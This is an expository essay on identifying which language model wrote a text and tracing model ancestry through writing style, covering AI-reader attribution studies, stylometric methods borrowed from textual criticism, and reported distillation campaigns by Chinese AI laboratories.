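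Assistants probably share a style. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, found a similar noun-heavy style across models from several companies, and it was more pronounced in the versions trained for chat. They measured Biber's 67 linguistic features in 467,985 texts by human writers and 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, across eight genres, including recipes, poetry, news and Reddit posts. They averaged each feature for every combination of source and genre, and plotted the 96 resulting profiles along the two main directions of variation. The profiles grouped by genre rather than by source, so GPT-4's recipes were more like human recipes than like GPT-4's poems.

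This looks like bad news for the idiolect, but I would not read too much into it.

 

Biber chose his features because they differ between registers, so it is unsurprising that genre dominates a map based on them. A map of the two largest directions of variation can also hide smaller but consistent differences. A novelist's recipes would presumably resemble other recipes more than the novelist's own books, but that wouldn't mean the novelist has no style. Rallapalli and colleagues found that, within each genre, the choice of model generally mattered more than the method of picking each token, with exceptions such as GPT-2, MPT and Mistral.

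The finding does confirm that comparing one model's news with another's fiction would mainly measure genre. Training a classifier on models' stories and trying it on their news articles would test the third premise more directly. Sun and colleagues came close to this when they switched between collections of prompts, but they didn't sort the prompts by genre.

Instructions about format have little effect. When Sun and colleagues told the four small assistants to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Telling them to use plain text, without lists or bold type, lowered it to 91.4%.

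Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, constrained the models much more tightly, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large the same instructions for analysing political statements. Each model analysed 55 statements five times, and Dietrich removed the models' names from the results. A small classifier trained on these analyses, with a fifth category for unknown models, scored 0.991 (where 1 is perfect) on statements left out of its training and 0.978 on 24 entirely new statements. Some of the models' habits were easy to spot, such as GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

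The models in Dietrich's experiment wrote at a low temperature, 0.3, which made their outputs easier to classify. Because the experiment tested only one role, it shows that models remain distinguishable when they all follow the same instructions, but not that a model keeps the same habits when its instructions change.

Imitation is the hardest test of whether a model has a style of its own. Milička and colleagues found that some models, given the right settings, could continue a human text in very nearly the same style. The imitations of French novelists, by contrast, still showed traces of machine writing in their common words. An aidiolect is therefore best understood as a model's default way of writing, which a user can change, though often less than intended.

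### Naming the source of a single text

A trained classifier needs labelled examples of each model's writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, instead showed a language model a single text and asked which model had written it, much as one might ask a well-read critic. The reading model had no list of candidates, no samples for comparison and no web access.

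The texts came from 34 models made by 11 laboratories and released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote from the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. For the news articles, the model received only the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. After a few refusals, there were 2,542 English texts. Five models then acted as readers. Each had to list its observations, with quotations, and name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote the text.

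| Reader | Right laboratory, all texts | Right laboratory, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right laboratory, texts from the other eight | Right family | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
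| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 made only two mistakes on the 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both were on texts by Claude Opus 5.5, and it was right about every text from OpenAI and Google, so it wasn't simply recognising related models. Language made little difference. When the same 34 models wrote opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Bulgarian, Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98.2% of the pieces from these three companies.

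Desai and colleagues also compared the texts using Burrows' Delta, based on the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length. In all three genres, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was nearest to another model from its own laboratory. Two quite different methods therefore support the idea that a laboratory's models share a style, at least for these three companies.

Fable 5.2 named Anthropic for 297 of the 299 texts that Anthropic's models had written (99.3%). But it gave that answer 587 times in all, so only 50.6% of its "Anthropic" answers were right. The second percentage is the one that matters to someone trying to identify a text of unknown origin. Its "OpenAI" answers were even less reliable, and only 38.7% of the 776 were right.

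Nearly all the wrong answers were for texts from the other eight laboratories' models, which made up 21 of the 34. If the collection had contained only texts from the three big companies' models, every "Anthropic" answer would have been right. How far to trust such an answer therefore depends on which models could have written the text, and an investigator may have little idea which those are.

The 35.1% for the other eight laboratories is an average of very different results. Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 93.3% of texts by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and for 91.8% of those by Mistral Large 3. It never named the right laboratory for Kimi K3, Moonshot's later release, and attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude, which fits reports that Moonshot had trained on Claude's outputs.

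The readers almost always failed to name the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. A reader can hardly name a model that was released after its training data ended, or that the data barely covered, so these failures don't show that new versions lack habits of their own. The result for the Qwen models of different sizes suggests that a classifier trained on examples would find some differences between versions, although fewer than between laboratories.

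### The writing profiles of GPT, Claude and Gemini

Desai and colleagues used the readers' explanations to describe each laboratory's style. Four of the readers had produced 288,430 observations between them. Opus 5.5 grouped observations that made the same point in different words, then labelled each observation without being told which reader had made it or which laboratory it pointed to. The researchers kept the traits that a reader cited much more often for one laboratory's texts than for any other's. The table lists some of the traits that Opus 5.5 or Argon often cited.

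| | Stories | News | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Aphorisms, sparse dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Hedged claims, admitted gaps in the evidence, no comma before the last "and" in a list | Aphorisms, hedged claims |
| Claude | Clauses strung together with "and", quiet endings, recurring motifs | Polished quotations, spaces around dashes | Accurate real-world detail, concessions to the other side |
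| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, stock names for characters | Stock names for invented people, dramatic adjectives | Clichés, dramatic adjectives |

Fable 5.2 largely agreed with these profiles. The readers also noticed dry wit in Claude's writing and found that Gemini invented named sources and quotations for its news articles.

None of the traits in the table appears in all three genres. GPT uses aphorisms in stories and opinion pieces but not in news, and it hedges in news and opinion pieces but not in stories. A laboratory's style may be a different set of habits for each genre, with only some overlap. That would explain how genre can outweigh source on Biber's features while readers still recognise the source in every genre.

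The task may also have produced some of the news traits. A model given only a topic and a length has to invent details or leave them out. GPT tended to leave them out, while Gemini tended to invent them. This is a real difference in behaviour, but it might disappear if both had a reporter's notes to work from.

Fable 5.2 identified the Gemini 3 Flash story partly from its mixture of curly and straight apostrophes. According to its explanation, the stylistic habits alone could have fitted several models. Punctuation is a legitimate part of an idiolect, but anyone can change it with a single search-and-replace. Sun and colleagues' classifier lost only two percentage points without punctuation or formatting, so the differences between laboratories go beyond these features, at least in the models they tested.

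### Evidence that models write alike

Several studies from 2026 found that different models' outputs are strikingly similar, which seems hard to reconcile with nearly perfect identification. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used the simplest test, asking 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a cheese, and also simply to pick a word. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

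The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with published norms, which are based largely on American undergraduates. In those norms, 31% of people named an oak first when asked for a tree. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only the first.

Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it was, given what the other models had answered:

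$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the number of times other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores about 3. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, with an average score of 1.00 bits over all the categories, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conventional, with 5.30.

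Individual models still have their own preferences. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit eight times out of eight, although most models chose apple for the fruit. Models from the same family also tended to give the same rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected if relatives shared only how often they avoid the obvious answer and how far they stray from it. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model, both descended from the same pre-trained base, had different favourite answers in 40 of the 96 categories. This is some of the better evidence that exact versions have their own habits, and it suggests that further training can create them.

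It is less certain that models are becoming more alike than that they are alike now. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave increasingly conventional answers, but several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, no overall trend remained. Parikh's test also doesn't measure style, because its one-word answers have hardly any.

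In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that all nine recent models they tested used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that suit living things. Most also strung more nouns together and placed related words further apart. The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards packing information into few words, which makes text harder to read. As a first test, they trained a model with a penalty for length, and its language became less like that of humans. But they also report substantial variation between model families.

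To check how much this dense style could explain, Desai and colleagues measured six of its features in their own texts and calculated how well these predicted the habits used in their Burrows' Delta comparison. On average, the six features accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in each habit, so differences between laboratories could still explain much of the rest.

Models are harder to identify only when their answers resemble those of other models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) instead measured similarity within a single model, collecting 50 answers from it to each of 100 open-ended questions and measuring how close those answers were in meaning. A model that repeats itself scores as highly uniform on this measure, even though the repetition makes it easier to recognise.

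Two models can be distinguishable even if their styles are very similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that "the" makes up 6.5% of human prose, 5.5% of one model's and 5.0% of another's. The models are then closer to each other than either is to human prose. In a 1,000-word text, the count for "the" would vary by about seven through chance, while the models differ by only five, so this word alone isn't enough to tell them apart reliably. But if fifty words differed by as much and varied independently, combining them would identify the correct model more than 99% of the time. Real word frequencies are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Mosteller and Wallace used the same principle to distinguish Hamilton from Madison, who also wrote very much alike.

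### Whether an AI reader's judgment is a humanities method

An AI reader works more like a critic than like Burrows' Delta. It quotes a passage, says what is telling about it and reaches a verdict, and another reader can look at the passage and disagree. Unlike Delta, it may give a different answer when the analysis is repeated, and its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Human connoisseurs have the same problem, but art historians and editors have still relied on them.

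Unlike most connoisseurs, Desai and colleagues' readers have a measured record of accuracy, because the researchers knew who had written every text and could count the mistakes. Fluent explanations turned out to be no guide to accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol attributed 93% of the texts to OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed 99% to them, and both gave reasons every time. The traits they associated with GPT appeared more often in their comments on other laboratories' texts than in their comments on GPT's.

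Results also depend on which model reads the text in tasks simpler than naming an author. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from different companies measured the same texts. Newer models agreed more than older ones. For example, the correlation between their counts of specific items in a text was 0.75, up from 0.43. But the companies' models still disagreed on measurements other than sentiment, which had been consistent all along, and the study warns against relying on any one of them.

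Stylometry can partly check the readers' judgements. Desai and colleagues ranked models from outside the three big companies by how often readers attributed their texts to Claude, and again by how much closer Burrows' Delta placed them to Claude than to GPT. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The readers were evidently responding to countable features of the writing, even when they named the wrong company.

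That supports the readers' verdicts more than their descriptions. The profiles record how often readers mentioned a trait, and a reader might mention Gemini's clichés because people online complain about them. A short program can independently check for some traits, such as dashes with spaces around them or missing commas in lists, but not for dry wit. For traits like wit, the evidence is that several AI readers noticed the same thing, and two of the three best readers were made by the company whose output they praised as witty.

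## Tracing which model learned from which

The AI readers mistakenly attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. K3 may read like Claude because it learned from Claude, since a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its habits. Alternatively, the readers might have failed to recognise K3 and attributed its texts to a familiar model. Editors of ancient texts face a similar problem when no record survives of which manuscript a scribe copied.

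### How textual critics build a family tree

An editor collects the surviving copies of a work and compares them word by word. Each place where two copies differ is a variant. For each variant, the editor uses grammar, metre and sense to decide which reading the author probably wrote and which is a scribe's mistake.

Editors can work out how copies are related only from the mistakes they share. Two copies that leave out the same line probably descend from an earlier copy that left it out too, whereas two copies with the same correct word may have inherited it separately from the original, because every careful scribe would have kept it. Editors give most weight to errors that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently and that a later scribe would be unlikely to notice and correct. The same invented place name in two copies is therefore far stronger evidence than the same confusion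 of two similar letters.

The editor then groups the inferred ancestors by their shared errors in the same way, until the tree reaches the earliest copy that the evidence can support. Errors also help to show the direction of copying. A manuscript that has all of another's errors and several of its own is probably a copy of that manuscript, because mistakes accumulate with copying.

Odd phrases can be used to build a family tree of models, much as copying errors are used for manuscripts. In this invented example, four models each wrote many stories, and human writers almost never use any of the three phrases.

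| Model | "a quiet arithmetic" | "patient as salt" | "the hinge of the hour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes |

All four models also use thousands of ordinary phrases, which are not evidence of ancestry. The odd phrases suggest that A and B learned from one source and C and D from another. D may have learned directly from C, since it uses C's odd phrase and one more, but a shared teacher could have produced the same pattern.

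Suppose a developer trains a fifth model, E, on the outputs of both B and C, and E uses both "a quiet arithmetic" and "patient as salt". If each phrase arises once on a family tree and passes to all later descendants, then for any two phrases, the groups of models that use them must either be separate or sit one inside the other. Here, A, B and E use one phrase, and C, D and E use the other. The groups overlap only at E, so no such tree fits.

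A clustering program will still draw a tree. If it measures distance by counting the phrases on which two models differ, A and B are 0 apart and join first. Several pairs are then tied at a distance of 1. If the program joins C and D next, E is 1 from the first pair and an average of 1.5 from the second, so E joins A and B. This happens only because D has a phrase of its own, and the tree doesn't show that E also learned from C.

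E has mixed descent, like a manuscript whose scribe consulted two earlier copies. Paul Maas, who set out the rules of the method in 1927, admitted that nobody had found a solution to this problem. One response is to draw a network in which E has two parents, but that requires far more evidence than two phrases, since E might have produced one of them by chance. Twenty unusual phrases shared with each group would be hard to explain as coincidence.

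### How training differs from copying

Scribes reproduce a fixed text, so an editor can compare two copies line by line. Distillation passes on a teacher model's tendencies, but the student model writes new texts, so there are no matching lines to compare. An investigator has to compare how often each model does something. A student may use a phrase common in its teacher's output a third as often as the teacher does, which makes it harder to tell whether the two models share a habit at all.

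Models also have no original text to show which of their habits are errors. Ordinary human usage is the nearest substitute, but it varies by genre and period, and overusing a word is not a mistake in the way that skipping a line is. Errors in a manuscript usually stay there unless somebody corrects them, but a developer can remove a model's inherited habits through further training, or delete telltale phrases from the training data beforehand.

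A developer may also use a teacher model for only one kind of work, such as writing code, so the student model's essays may show little trace of it. Some inherited traits may not appear in the wording. A model can descend from another by starting from its weights or by learning from its outputs. Two models built from the same weights may sound different after further training, and models with unrelated weights may sound alike because they learned from the same teacher.

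An investigator can give all the models the same prompts and generate as much text as necessary, which is an advantage over working with manuscripts.

### Family trees built from models' outputs

*Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) describes a tool by Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench language model tests. "Slop" is a dismissive name for stock machine prose. The tool collects each model's creative writing and profiles the phrases that model uses unusually often. A program borrowed from biology then draws a family tree based on how similar the profiles are.

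In May 2025, Paech found that a new version of DeepSeek's R1 model had moved on this tree from OpenAI's models to Google's. Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic training data, which is text written by models to train other models. This was a reasonable guess, but the tree couldn't have shown that a model had learned from more than one source. A model trained on text from both companies, with more from Gemini than before, might have moved the same way on the tree.

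Breunig also notes that many models now name fantasy characters "Elara", a name that once distinguished some models from others. A name that every model uses, like a correct reading found in every manuscript, doesn't help show which ones are related. Convergence therefore removes some of the best evidence for a family tree and can make unrelated models look related.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri took their method from population genetics in *PhyloLM* (2024). They treat a short piece of text as a gene and the ways a model might continue it as variants of that gene. They sample each model's continuations many times, keep only the first few characters, and compare the frequencies. If $P(a \mid g)$ and $Q(a \mid g)$ are the frequencies with which two models give continuation $a$ after text $g$, their similarity is

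$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P(a \mid g)\,Q(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P(a \mid g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} Q(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance between them is $-\ln S$. Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 90% and 10% of the time and the other 80% and 20%, the distance is about 0.01. If the second model's preferences are 10% and 90%, the distance is about 1.5. The resulting trees matched many known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models.

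The method suits base models better than chat models. A base model will continue half a sentence, but an assistant may reply with a question about what the user wants. The first few characters of that reply reflect how the assistant was trained to converse more than which model it learned from. Hidden instructions from the company that runs the assistant can also change those characters. This weakness matters because the disputed cases of distillation mostly involve chat models.

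In *LLM DNA* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared models by their whole answers. They gave 305 models the same prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compressed these lists into one short list per model. The distances between the short lists revealed some relationships that no developer had documented. These are the most interesting results of this kind of work and the hardest to check, because there is no record to compare them with.

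All these methods measure resemblance and then interpret it as descent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured resemblance for a different purpose, to find models that won't all fail together. They compressed pairs of answers with a program like the ones that make zip files. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of answer $x$, and $C(xy)$ is the size of two answers compressed together, the distance is

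$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Two answers that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 together are 0.75 apart. If they shared more patterns and compressed to 1,500 bytes together, the distance would be about 0.42. The researchers also shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of each original distance that the shuffled versions could predict. This kept answers from seeming related just because they had similar lengths or used the same characters.

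Among 38 models, pairs that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often in all ten groups of test questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting for the models' ability and the similarity of their answers' meaning. Shared wrong answers are the closest equivalent to scribes' shared errors, and Tieman and Markou treat them much as an editor would. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. If nearly every model that misses a question chooses the same wrong option, two models that agree on it are no more likely to be related.

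But Tieman and Markou don't treat their measure as a test of ancestry. They point out that the patterns could come from a model's weights, its later training, its instructions, the method of choosing tokens, or a combination of these. The same caution applies to Paech's tree and to the trees from *PhyloLM* and *LLM DNA*.

### Reconstructing descent from documents

Besides errors, editors use records of where a copy came from, such as a scribe's note or an old library catalogue. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, looked for equivalent records for language models. Their system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read technical reports, code and dataset descriptions. It lists the models and datasets that each release depended on, then repeats the search for everything on the list.

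ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies behind four releases with unusually good public documentation, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, part of the training data for a research assistant called DR Tulu goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project, ScholarQA. Some of the dependencies were unknown even to the models' own developers. If developers can lose track of which models theirs learned from, a company not mentioning a teacher model is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

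These chains make it risky to build trees from style. A model may have picked up Claude's habits from a dataset that somebody else made with Claude, or from another model that had learned from Claude. Resemblance to Claude isn't enough to distinguish these cases from direct training on Claude's outputs.

Documents also reveal relationships that stylistic analysis would probably miss. Developers use models to filter training data, read scanned pages, rewrite text and grade answers. Adhikesaven and colleagues separate direct dependencies, which affect the new model's training, from indirect ones, such as a model used only in evaluations that guided the developers' decisions. They argue that many dependencies, including using a model as a filter, leave little or no trace in the finished model's weights.

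Every dependency in ModSleuth's results comes from an official source, so the system should rarely report a teacher model that wasn't used. But it finds only what developers have declared, and Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. A company that broke another company's terms of service to collect training data is unlikely to disclose this, so an outsider may have only the model's writing as evidence.

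### Newer models that write like Claude or GPT

The best available test of whether writing style can reveal such a teacher comes from Desai and colleagues, who got the idea from the AI readers' answers. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate reader, recognised most of Moonshot's and Alibaba's older models but almost none of their newest ones.

| Model | Laboratory | Released | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory |
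|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | September 2025 | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba | April 2026 | 89% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | September 2026 | 0% |

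The three best readers attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They attributed to GPT most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and the newest models from the Chinese company MiniMax.

Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, but it recognised every text by GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, and by Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. Its unfamiliarity with the newest models therefore doesn't seem enough to explain its results for Kimi K3. A reader can evidently recognise a new model if its style is close to that of the laboratory's earlier models, so Kimi K3 must have changed more from its predecessors than those two models did from theirs.

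To check the readers' answers, Desai and colleagues used Burrows' Delta with the same words and features as in their comparison of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They calculated each model's average score on every feature. They compared two models only on prompts that both had answered, so topic couldn't explain the differences. Then they tested whether each laboratory's new release was closer to Claude, GPT or Gemini than its previous release was. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 random selections of the prompts to check whether a few unusual prompts explained the results, and they set a stricter threshold for significance because they made many comparisons.

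The Delta results matched the readers' judgements. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were nearest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were nearest to a GPT model. Apart from Qwen3.8 27B, these new releases had a Delta distance of between 0.21 and 0.24 from their nearest neighbour. The same laboratories' older models were at least 0.27 from theirs.

For comparison, Desai and colleagues split each model's texts into two random halves and found a distance of about 0.2 between the halves. The distance between Kimi K3 and its nearest Claude neighbour was barely larger. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the resemblance, because the halves contain fewer texts and small samples differ more by chance. Still, these distances are very small for models from different companies.

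In news articles and opinion pieces, MiniMax's M2.5 was nearest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its successor, M3, was nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The readers also mostly answered Claude for M2.5 and nearly always GPT for M3.

However, MiniMax released M2.5 five days before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, and M3 more than five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither MiniMax model is likely to have learned from its neighbour. M2.5 more plausibly learned from an earlier Claude model that was missing from the collection and whose habits Sonnet 4.6 shares. A textual editor would treat that earlier model as a lost copy from which both descend.

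Delta can't show the direction of influence either, because the distance from M2.5 to Claude is the same as from Claude to M2.5. Researchers have to infer the direction from other evidence, such as release dates or a sudden break with a laboratory's earlier style. Kimi K3 shows such a break, which makes it a better case than GLM-5.3. Fable 5.2 had never recognised more than about a quarter of any GLM model's texts, so its failure to recognise the latest one is not evidence of a change.

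### What companies and governments have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of this evidence depends on writing style, so it is an independent check on the stylometry.

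The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo from April that made a broader accusation. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

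More specific accusations followed in September. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic returned to the subject in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop says the report accused seven laboratories in China, including Alibaba and Zhipu.

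The table compares these accusations, including details that Desai and colleagues cite from the advisory and from Anthropic, with what the models' writing suggests.

| Model | Whose writing it resembles | Reported teacher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude | US advisory: Claude Fable 5, among others | Good |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude | Anthropic: Zhipu collected outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July 2026 | Good |
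| MiniMax M2.5 | Claude | Anthropic: MiniMax collected Claude's outputs | Good |
| MiniMax M3 | GPT | US advisory: MiniMax used both Claude and GPT-5 | Partial |
| Qwen3.8 Max | GPT | US advisory: Alibaba used both Claude and GPT-5 | Partial |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Earlier Qwen models | Anthropic: Alibaba used Claude for Qwen3.5 to 3.7 | Poor |
| Grok 4.7 | GPT | Elon Musk: xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models | Good, but Musk named no version |

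The dates strengthen the case that Kimi K3 learned from Claude. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and reported that Moonshot had collected Claude's outputs between May and July. Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The collection that Desai and colleagues analysed included neither Fable 5 nor Opus 4.8, which Zhipu reportedly used. Delta could therefore point to the Claude family but could not identify the reported teacher in either case.

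Musk's statement is strong evidence for a different reason: he runs xAI, made it under oath and had no obvious reason to invent it. It also fits Sun and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which a classifier trained without Grok labelled most of Grok-2's texts as ChatGPT's.

A model may have been trained on Claude's outputs even if it doesn't write like Claude. Alibaba was responsible for the largest campaign to collect Claude's outputs that Anthropic had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Yet Qwen3.8 Max, which followed, sounds like GPT, which suggests that the amount of text collected doesn't determine how a model writes. Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B in April, before the months covered by the 151 million figure, but it reportedly belongs to a generation trained with Claude's help.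 Fable 5.2 still identified it as Alibaba's 89% of the time.

The reason may be what the companies wanted from Claude. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it described in February targeted coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. A model could learn a lot from Claude about fixing code without learning how Claude ends a short story. In some cases Claude graded other answers, which would pass on its preferences more than its writing style.

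By September, Anthropic was also accusing Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies, 93.5 The Lloyd reported. Ordinary conversations include far more general writing than a batch of coding questions, so this practice could explain how Kimi K3 acquired Claude's prose style. It could also mean that researchers who test a model through its maker's own service receive some answers from Claude. They can avoid this by running the model's published weights on other computers.

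The reports also show that a simple family tree would be inadequate. CyberScoop says that, according to the advisory, Moonshot used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3. DeepSeek reportedly used five versions of ChatGPT, four of Claude, two of Gemini, and Grok 4 for models that included R1, so a tree that gave R1 a single parent would have been wrong. This lends some support to Paech's inference in 2025, well before the advisory appeared, that DeepSeek was using Gemini's outputs, but it doesn't confirm that DeepSeek had switched from one company to the other.

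These reports come from interested parties. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and it uses the February report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The US agencies are investigating companies in a rival country. More importantly, account records can show that a company collected outputs but usually can't show what it did with them. The best evidence of what a company did with outputs concerns MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic detected before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

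### Other explanations for the resemblance

Some of the AI readers did default to familiar names. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 93% to it, although Fable 5.2 recognised most of them as Moonshot's. If the answers from Opus and Gemini were the only evidence, Kimi K2 would look almost as much like a copy of Claude as K3 does.

The readers' explanations help to separate the two cases. Desai and colleagues counted a model as sharing one of Claude's traits if the share of its texts in which readers noted the trait passed a threshold. The threshold was halfway between Claude's rate and the higher of GPT's and Gemini's rates, so if those were 60% and 20%, it would be 40%. All three readers found Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and individual readers also found its spaced dashes, parenthetical asides and endings that return to the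 opening. They found these traits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models, even when they attributed those models' texts to Claude.

A reader that has decided a text is Claude's may then notice whatever fits that decision, so the traits are not fully independent of the attributions. Delta avoids this problem because it only counts words. The readers' tendency to answer "Claude" rather than "GPT" correlated with Delta's distances (0.85, as described earlier), and about as strongly for each reader separately. Readers who were guessing familiar names would not have produced that pattern.

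Shared web data is a more serious rival explanation. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated. A developer who trains a model on recent web pages will therefore unintentionally include a lot of writing by popular assistants. This could make new models increasingly resemble the most widely used assistants.

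Web data is a less convincing explanation for changes as abrupt as these. MiniMax's models went from resembling Claude to resembling GPT in under four months, and K3 lost the style that readers had recognised in K2.6 three months earlier. If web data alone were responsible, laboratories that draw on much the same pages should have drifted in much the same direction. But a developer could have changed its web data or its filtering between releases, and outsiders cannot rule that out.

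Models may also be converging, for reasons unrelated to copying, on the dense style that Clark and colleagues described. To test this, Desai and colleagues subtracted the part of each stylistic habit that their six measures of density could predict, then measured the distances again using what was left.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model in every genre, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. The movement towards GPT was as large as before, and 16 of its 18 shifts remained statistically significant. The movement towards Claude weakened, and only 7 of its 12 shifts remained significant. GLM-5.3 kept 71% of its movement and Kimi K3 kept 48%.

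About half of K3's apparent movement towards Claude could therefore come from a way of writing that many recent models share. Outside reports give the case that K3 learned from Claude some of the best support, but the stylometric evidence for it is weaker than the raw distances suggest. The control also covers only density, and models might converge in other ways, such as preferring quiet endings, because different companies pay people with similar tastes to rate their models' stories.

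This control would not rule out indirect inheritance. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a month after Moonshot released K3, and both companies publish their models' weights. GLM-5.3 could in principle have acquired some of Claude's habits from K3, or both models could have acquired them from a third party's dataset of Claude's answers. Anthropic's account records make it likely that both companies collected Claude's answers directly, but the models' writing is consistent with any of these routes.

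The evidence would be stronger if researchers had made the comparison before the reports appeared. Desai and colleagues published in December 2026, three months after the advisory, and they knew which companies had been accused. Five of the eight laboratories outside the big three were accused in the reports of copying Claude, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax were also accused of copying GPT. For those three companies' models, a finding that pointed to either Claude or GPT would have matched some of the accusations.

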